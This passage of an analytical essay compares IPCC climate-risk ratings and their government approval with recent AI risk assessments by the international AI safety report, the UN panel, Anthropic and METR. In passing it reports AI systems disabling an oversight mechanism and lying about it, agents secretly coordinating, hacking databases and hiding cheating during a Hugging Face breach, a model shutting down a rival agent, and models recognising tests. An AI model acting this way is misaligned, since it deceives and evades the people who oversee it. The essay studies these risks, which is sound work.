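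One draft used green, yellow and red, but the authors dropped the green because people read it as "no risk". Another draft had a patch of blue at the bottom of the aggregate bar because some studies, including work by an economist on the team, found that slight warming would bring a net economic gain. The team removed the blue because other studies found losses even from slight warming. One economist recalled that the final version had rather more red than the authors had agreed on, because everyone was tired of fighting and assumed that nobody would take the diagram seriously. Other authors thought the colours extremely conservative.

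Smith and colleagues explained their choices more fully in the 2009 update, but some were still fairly arbitrary. They had medium confidence that warming of 1°C to 4°C would melt at least part of the Greenland ice sheet over centuries or longer, and they started the red for large-scale discontinuities at 2.5°C, the midpoint of that range. A more cautious team could have started it at 1°C with the same evidence. For aggregate impacts, they started the red just above 2°C on the basis of economic losses, but acknowledged that other measures, such as the number of people harmed, could justify a lower temperature. Choosing between these measures is a value judgement, so the ratings still depended on values even though Smith and colleagues had left governments to decide what counts as "dangerous".

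### Who kept the diagram out of the 2007 report

Governments approve the summary of each IPCC report sentence by sentence. In April 2007 they met in Brussels to approve a summary on the impacts of climate change, and the authors offered them an updated diagram. The published summary described the risks in words and left the diagram out.

Two years later Schneider, a lead author on the chapter, blamed China, the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia. He told *The New York Times* that they had called the diagram "too much of a 'judgment'", while Germany, the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand and others considered it essential. He thought the objection was illogical because the 2001 diagram had also been a judgement. According to *Keep it subdued*, a Hot Topic blog post about the newspaper's report, five other authors confirmed his account.

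Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 April 2007* (2007), a record from the time, gives a different account of the meeting. In the passage about the diagram, which Mahony quotes, Switzerland said the diagram was too vague, while Italy supported it because policymakers already knew the 2001 version. The United States asked for time to consider it and suggested putting it in a later report that would combine all the panel's findings. Spain wanted to keep it in the summary, but the next day the meeting agreed to leave it out. The passage mentions no objection from China, Russia or Saudi Arabia.

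The same record covers a dispute about a sentence on "dangerous anthropogenic interference". The United States wanted to delete the sentence and Saudi Arabia agreed, but Russia objected. Delegates eventually accepted a British proposal that didn't mention the treaty.

The two accounts of the diagram don't strictly contradict each other. The Bulletin's passage is only a few lines long and must leave out much of what delegates said. Schneider was describing a meeting at which he had fought for the diagram and lost. Both accounts report American reluctance, so the evidence for it is good. The claim about the other three governments depends on the authors' memories. Switzerland's comment suggests that doubts weren't confined to large producers of fossil fuels.

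The updated diagram was also easy to block on procedural grounds, because a small group of authors had decided over dinner to propose it, too late to include it in the underlying chapter. Some scientists found it too subjective, as did referees at *Nature* and *Science*, where the authors later submitted it. It appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2009.

Governments put pressure on the ratings from both directions in their comments on drafts. The United States wrote 39% of the 274 government comments on the 2007 chapter and complained that it strayed "too far from the science into normative policy judgements". Germany wanted more about the effects of warming below 2°C, partly because politicians were discussing that limit. In 2001 it had objected that the diagram made serious harm look distant when corals were already bleaching and glaciers retreating. Mahony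 thinks economic interests don't fully explain such differences. American regulators usually expect proof of harm, preferably in numbers, while German environmental law favours acting on early warnings.

The panel avoided giving a total but was still accused of passing judgement. Governments approved the five written ratings but not a diagram that showed them all at once. Schneider wrote that many delegations demanded the diagram because words are less powerful than a colourful chart. Its opponents may have resisted it for the same reason, though the meeting record doesn't show that.

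The diagram returned in the panel's next major report, in 2014, with a better account of how it was made. *Burning Embers*, by Zommers, Marbaix and colleagues, explains that the report's authors identified 102 key risks, sorted them into eight groups and used these to rate the five reasons for concern. They also gave a confidence level for each change of colour. Yellow was now defined more factually, as harm that scientists had detected and attributed to climate change with at least medium confidence. In 2019 two special reports introduced formal procedures for collecting the experts' judgements. Zommers and colleagues, many of whom had worked on IPCC reports, acknowledge that the 2001 authors neither worked systematically nor documented how they reached their judgements.

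### The 2021 approval meeting

Critics of component ratings might expect an overall statement to be harder for advocates to attack. The IPCC's 2021 meeting on the physical science of climate change is a useful test because governments had to approve both detailed ratings and headline conclusions. About 300 delegates took part online, and IISD's *IPCC assessment of climate change science finds many changes are irreversible* reports that they negotiated line by line for eleven days.

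*Uncertainty* draws on Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 26 July* (2021) to show how delegates used the panel's own rules about wording. Saudi Arabia, the most persistent, opened by pointing out where the draft didn't use the panel's standard terms, and regularly asked for statements to be deleted if the authors could not quantify or clarify them.

Saudi Arabia also contested the first headline statement, that humans have unequivocally warmed the climate. "Unequivocally" is not on either of the panel's scales. India added that confidence in human influence differed between the atmosphere, the ocean and the land. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired the meeting, replied that the sentence was a statement of fact, and the authors agreed. The delegates kept the claim but replaced "climate system" with "atmosphere, ocean, and land", and Saudi Arabia accepted this after one more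 small edit.

In a later paragraph, Saudi Arabia wanted to call a cause of warming "main" instead of "dominant", because "dominant" was not a standard term. It also argued that "more than 50%" corresponded to "likely", not "very likely". This confused the share of warming due to a cause with the probability that the claim about it was true. In the approved summary, a "main driver" is a cause responsible for more than half of a change, and scientists can be 90% sure that a cause produced more than half of the warming.

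Germany, by contrast, said several times that a statement of fact needed no likelihood term, and asked why the draft called it only "virtually certain" that land would keep warming faster than the ocean. The authors answered that natural variability could temporarily hide the difference, so the statement was not quite a fact.

The meeting supports part of the critics' charge, because a government used the grading rules to delay and weaken findings. But the government used them against a headline conclusion as well as detailed ratings. The headline conclusion survived because the evidence for human influence was overwhelming and the authors could defend it as fact. Neither a statement that 2°C of warming was dangerous nor an estimate of a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe could be defended that way.

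The record also can't show what authors left out beforehand. *Uncertainty* cites interviews suggesting that they keep some contentious findings out of the summary because they expect a fight over them. Grist's *Why you should believe the IPCC* argues that if governments that oppose climate policy have approved every line, readers can be confident that the report doesn't exaggerate. That is a good reason to trust what remains in the summary, but the omissions may lead it to understate the danger. An AI panel could avoid much of this problem by publishing without governments' approval, though governments might then feel less bound by its findings.

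### Where the 2°C and 1.5°C limits came from

The 2°C limit is older than the diagram. In 1990 an international advisory group on greenhouse gases called 2°C "an upper limit beyond which the risks of grave damage to ecosystems" would increase rapidly. A year later the researchers Pier Vellinga and Rob Swart presented the group's thinking as a traffic light that turned amber at 1°C and red at 2°C. They urged governments to keep warming "well below 2℃". Mahony and Hulme say this was the first proposal to base global climate policy on a maximum temperature. The European Union adopted the 2°C limit in 1996, five years before the IPCC published its five coloured bars, and EU heads of government reaffirmed it in 2005.

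The 2°C limit preceded the diagram, so the diagram can't have been its source. Some of the influence ran in the other direction, because the traffic light was one of the models for the diagram. The limit also influenced the 2007 chapter. A draft graph had a line at 2°C labelled with the European Union's name. Australia objected that the EU's endorsement was a political matter, so the authors kept the line at the same temperature but renamed it a "representative threshold of 1.4°C", measured from 1990.

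Governments worldwide adopted a 2°C limit on warming at a UN conference in 2010. In the 2015 Paris Agreement they promised to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C, which small island states had long demanded. *A methodological framework to operationalize climate risk management* says the diagram informed both limits. *Threshold, budget and deadline* more cautiously argues that the diagram helped establish the idea that there is a threshold at all, and notes that the IPCC never explicitly prescribed either limit.

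The 2009 ratings give a reason for the stricter limit. Warming of 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures is 0.9°C above 1990, roughly where the bars for threatened systems and extreme weather turned red. At 2°C both were red, and the bar for the distribution of impacts was turning red. A government that cared mostly about worldwide economic losses could still have looked at the aggregate bar and found 2°C acceptable. The ratings showed what an extra half degree would put at risk, and the governments decided that those risks mattered. They then asked the IPCC for a special report on 1.5°C, which it published in 2018, three years after they adopted the goal.

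Defenders of component ratings can fairly cite this as a success. The panel rated the risks and governments chose the limit, so nobody could accuse the scientists of choosing it for them. But governments drew on more than the ratings. Experts outside the IPCC had proposed an overall figure in 1990, and it was available to negotiators throughout. Governments could also express both the danger and the limit in terms of a single measured quantity, global temperature. AI risk has no equivalent measure, so governments that receive separate ratings of it would probably find it harder to turn them into a limit themselves.

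## Recent AI risk assessments written for governments and the public

At a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, world leaders asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. The second edition of the resulting assessment, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), devotes eight pages to the danger of losing control of AI systems but gives no probability for it. Meanwhile, AI companies have begun to publish overall judgements of the risk from their own systems.

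### Loss of control in the international report

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to it. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who could comment on drafts but not block them. Narayanan was a senior adviser and Kapoor was one of the writers. Both think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable for policy.

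Loss of control here means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues name three things that would have to be true, which work much like component claims:

- **Capabilities:** the systems are able to undermine human control. In one laboratory test, a model that had to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. But AI systems still lost track of long tasks, and they could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power for copies of themselves.
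- **Propensity:** the systems tend to use those abilities harmfully, because someone directs them to or because they have acquired goals that nobody intended. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether the misbehaviour seen so far foreshadows anything worse.
- **Deployment:** people give the systems the opportunity. This depends on how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what the systems can reach and what they have permission to do.

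The only firm finding among these, that current systems lacked the necessary capabilities, rested on evidence published before December 2025. By September 2026, the UN's scientific panel had found three very similar conditions present together when AI agents breached Hugging Face, although that was far from a permanent loss of control. A minister who had read the three parts separately could see which one to reassess. The report's overall description of the risk, "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", would have been the same before and after the breach.

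Bengio and colleagues trace expert disagreement about loss of control to different expectations about AI capabilities, propensities and deployment, which helps a minister decide what to ask. But they describe the two camps only as experts who find loss of control implausible and experts who find it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention. The second camp could include both someone who put the risk at one in a thousand and someone who put it at one in two.

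Pressure from governments can't easily explain this vagueness, because Bengio's writers had full discretion over their text, whereas delegates negotiate the summaries of climate reports line by line. The writers point instead to gaps in the research, including a lack of detailed work on how loss of control might happen and on how uncertain the estimates are. They add that it is hard to say when AI models would be likely enough to undermine control to warrant mandatory precautions. A minister would need that threshold, and nobody can apply it without at least a rough judgement of the likelihood.

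The report makes no specific policy recommendations because its purpose is to summarise evidence for policymakers. As with the IPCC, that doesn't explain why the report gives no probability. It still comes fairly close to giving advice, suggesting that managing loss of control could require "substantial advance preparation" and that several layers of safeguards are more robust than one.

### The evidence dilemma

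Bengio and colleagues aim to help governments with an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage.

A minister needs more than a description of the dilemma to decide whether to pay for a costly measure, because which mistake is worse depends partly on how likely the damage is.

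The new edition includes forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do. It sets out four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration, and Bengio's foreword says the writers drew on the Forecasting Research Institute and the OECD to help policymakers understand the range of outcomes. The writers did not go on to forecast whether those abilities would lead to a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor would have them stop at roughly the same point.

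### The UN panel's first report

The UN General Assembly approved its own panel in February 2026, by 117 votes to 2. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) lists the United States and Paraguay as the two opponents. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says the members serve three years and must publish an assessment every year. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the journalist Maria Ressa.

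The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns in its preliminary report of July 2026 that the gap between AI capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". "May" is compatible with any probability above zero. The panel states other findings much more firmly, for example that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems "are lacking". The executive summary doesn't attach a confidence level or a defined likelihood term to either statement, so readers have to infer the panel's confidence from its wording. The panel could have used the IPCC's scales without predicting anything about human extinction, for example by giving high confidence to the finding about control methods and reporting limited evidence on what would follow from it.

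The members offer "broad consensus", and none has to endorse every point. This lets 40 people from very different countries and disciplines publish together, but readers can't tell how many of them would accept the sentence about catastrophe.

The General Assembly also restricted the panel to non-military uses of AI. This excludes autonomous weapons, as well as the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military. If the panel gave an overall probability of catastrophe, the figure would omit some of the routes to catastrophe that worry people most, and the panel would have to say so beside the number.

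### What governments asked the assessors for

Critics of component ratings assume that policymakers want an overall verdict. The two international mandates only partly support this assumption. Bengio and colleagues say governments started the international report so that institutions could act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of the risks, which requires some idea of the likelihood. But this is the researchers' description of what governments wanted, and it doesn't mention an overall figure for catastrophe.

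The UN panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreement, which it can do without reaching a verdict. In forewords to the international report, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, called for a shared understanding of AI capabilities, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, an Indian minister, noted the "limited quantitative benchmarks" in AI risk management. Neither asked how likely a catastrophe is, but forewords are polite, and a minister might well ask an adviser that question in private.

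### Anthropic's eight claims and one rating

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gives both component ratings and an overall judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, builds its case about misaligned AI on eight claims. In shortened form, they are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
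3. Unknown misalignment that is severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from the pervasive kind.
7. The analysis covers the relevant threats sufficiently.
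8. The risk that someone deliberately builds in misalignment is low.

An overall assessment follows. Six months earlier Anthropic had rated this risk "very low", and in August it raised the rating to "low".

Unlike Carlsmith's premises, the claims don't form a chain. Four arguments support Claim 3, for instance. They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic rates pervasive misalignment as "unlikely" on two of these grounds and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two, yet concludes from all four together that it is "very unlikely". This reasoning can be sound only if the four pieces of evidence are independent. Anthropic acknowledges in the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would weaken the evidence from the behaviour tests, and might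 also weaken the evidence from earlier models that passed similar tests.

The word "low" is also hard to use in a decision. The $50 billion inspection programme described earlier is worth its cost if the risk is above 0.5%, but "low" could mean 0.1% to one reader and 2% to another.

### The same rating for different reasons

In October, the evaluation group METR assessed this part of Anthropic's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models in July was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would reveal a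 higher risk if there were one.

A minister who saw only the two ratings would conclude that the company and its reviewers agreed. The reasons matter because they affect how long the rating will last. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to be misaligned, to be capable enough to cause one and to get past the safeguards. Each probability below assumes the ones before it, and all of them are invented:

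| Why the risk is low | Misaligned | Capable enough | Gets past safeguards | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good training and safeguards | 5% | 50% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Limited capabilities | 40% | 2.5% | 50% | 0.5% |

If the next model is certain to be capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 1% in the first row and 20% in the second. An official who accepted the first explanation might wait for next year's report, while one who accepted the second would want better safeguards before the company trained another model.

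The overall judgement is also useful, because Jurkovic and colleagues' criticisms alone would probably have alarmed many readers. Their best guess makes clear that they thought the evidence was poor and the present danger was low, two opinions that are easy to confuse.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

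METR has also reviewed other Anthropic assessments, including the company's 2025 case that two Claude models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging human efforts. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers Anthropic's February 2026 argument about AI systems that automate research and development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) covers the August version of that argument.

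| Assessment | Anthropic's rating | METR's view of the rating | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, 2025 | Very low but not negligible | Agreed | Doubts about one claim slightly lowered its confidence |
| Automated research, February 2026 | Very low | Not adequately supported | The case rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff |
| Misalignment, August 2026 | Low | Agreed, as a best guess | Capabilities, not safeguards, kept the risk low |
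| Automated research, August 2026 | Low | Agreed | The models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

METR accepted the rating in three of the four cases but disputed part of the argument in all four. The last case is the clearest example of what someone who read only the rating would miss, because the models could pose little danger in July and still have reached the point at which Anthropic intended to be warned of future danger.

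### Parts that the public cannot see

For the November review, METR had extensive access to private data, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that, in the larger investigation behind that review, some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk "were redacted".

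The public gets the conclusion of such a report but has to trust METR for part of the reasoning. A panel that publishes its grades and withholds its verdict has the opposite fault. METR did publish its estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can compare that estimate with the performance of public models, but not with that of the unreleased models METR could also consider.

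In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards on the basis of "opaque judgment", and that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that others can verify or falsify. Anthropic's eight claims are structured but hardly standardised, since no other company has to use the same eight or mean the same thing by "somewhat unlikely". Cotra's complaint applies equally to a bare overall rating and to component ratings whose evidence stays private.

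### How people have quoted the assessments

Critics fear that advocates will quote whichever component suits them. Press coverage of Anthropic's reports shows that this can happen even when the assessor has given an overall judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic rated the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". NDTV put the most frightening details in its headline, *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, and told readers that the model had assisted in developing chemical weapons. It also quoted Anthropic's milder wording, that in tests the model had supported efforts towards such weapons "in small ways". This finding concerned misuse by people, whereas the overall rating was about what the model might do by itself.

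NDTV printed the overall rating further down, so a careful reader could correct the impression left by the headline. If Anthropic had published only the component ratings, the article would have had no overall rating to include.

An overall rating can also be quoted selectively. Anthropic's August rating was "low" but higher than before. ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*, a Japanese article whose headline describes a model that stops at nothing, deceives humans and eliminates competitors, stressed the increase and reported that Mythos 5 had shut down a rival AI agent in one experiment. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* led with one of the limitations Anthropic lists, that models may recognise tests. A company spokesman could have responded to both articles just as accurately by quoting only the "low" rating.

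In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's proposals for federal legislation. One concerns a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Calvin adds that Anthropic later walked the letter back. The letter concerned a single component of the risk, the models' propensities, and in it Anthropic favoured the more reassuring reading. In its risk report, however, Anthropic treats some misalignment in its models as already known.

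The UN panel's first report also drew quite different responses. On a UN page presenting the report, Secretary-General António Guterres says that "the cost of waiting is rising" and urges leaders to act "without delay". The panel has no power to recommend this, but its executive summary makes his conclusion easy to reach. The summary describes the danger that proof will come too late but omits the other side of the evidence dilemma, Bengio and colleagues' warning about rules that come too early. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, calls the report's findings "independently verified", which is too strong for a preliminary survey of other people's research in which the panel lists many gaps in the evidence.

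Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance* opens with a different message from the same report, that countries will not share equally in AI's benefits unless governments invest in infrastructure and skills. The panel does say this, and at length. Still, a reader who began with this article would form a different idea of what the panel considers urgent than one who began with Guterres's response. Media Rights Agenda and Guterres both wanted governments to do more, so their responses don't show how a determined opponent of regulation would interpret the report.

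### One overall probability

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave an overall probability of AI takeover in public lectures in 2026. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, report it as "something like a coin flip" if people built AI systems as fast and as easily as they could. They use this estimate to support slowing AI development now.

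Christiano's 50% figure assumes that people take few precautions. He hopes they will do better, so quoting it as a 50% chance of takeover without that condition would misrepresent him. But a probability that assumes few precautions is the useful kind for a minister who is considering them. Christiano also thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high under realistic policies, but the summary of the lectures gives no number for that case, and a minister would need one to work out how much those policies reduced the risk.

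Two sceptics writing in Breakthrough Journal distrust such numbers altogether, but they and Christiano describe the Hugging Face breach in similar terms. The sceptics accept that the agents communicated secretly, broke instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. Christiano thinks these events unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles or aim to take over completely. The sceptics see little evidence that the agents acted "of their own volition", and regard them as powerful tools that people could misuse.

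Bengio and colleagues define deception and similar capabilities only by what a system does, without assuming anything about consciousness. Under those definitions, both sides could agree about what the agents did at Hugging Face without agreeing on whether the agents had a will of their own. They would still disagree about whether more capable systems would go further, but researchers can at least partly test that question of propensity.
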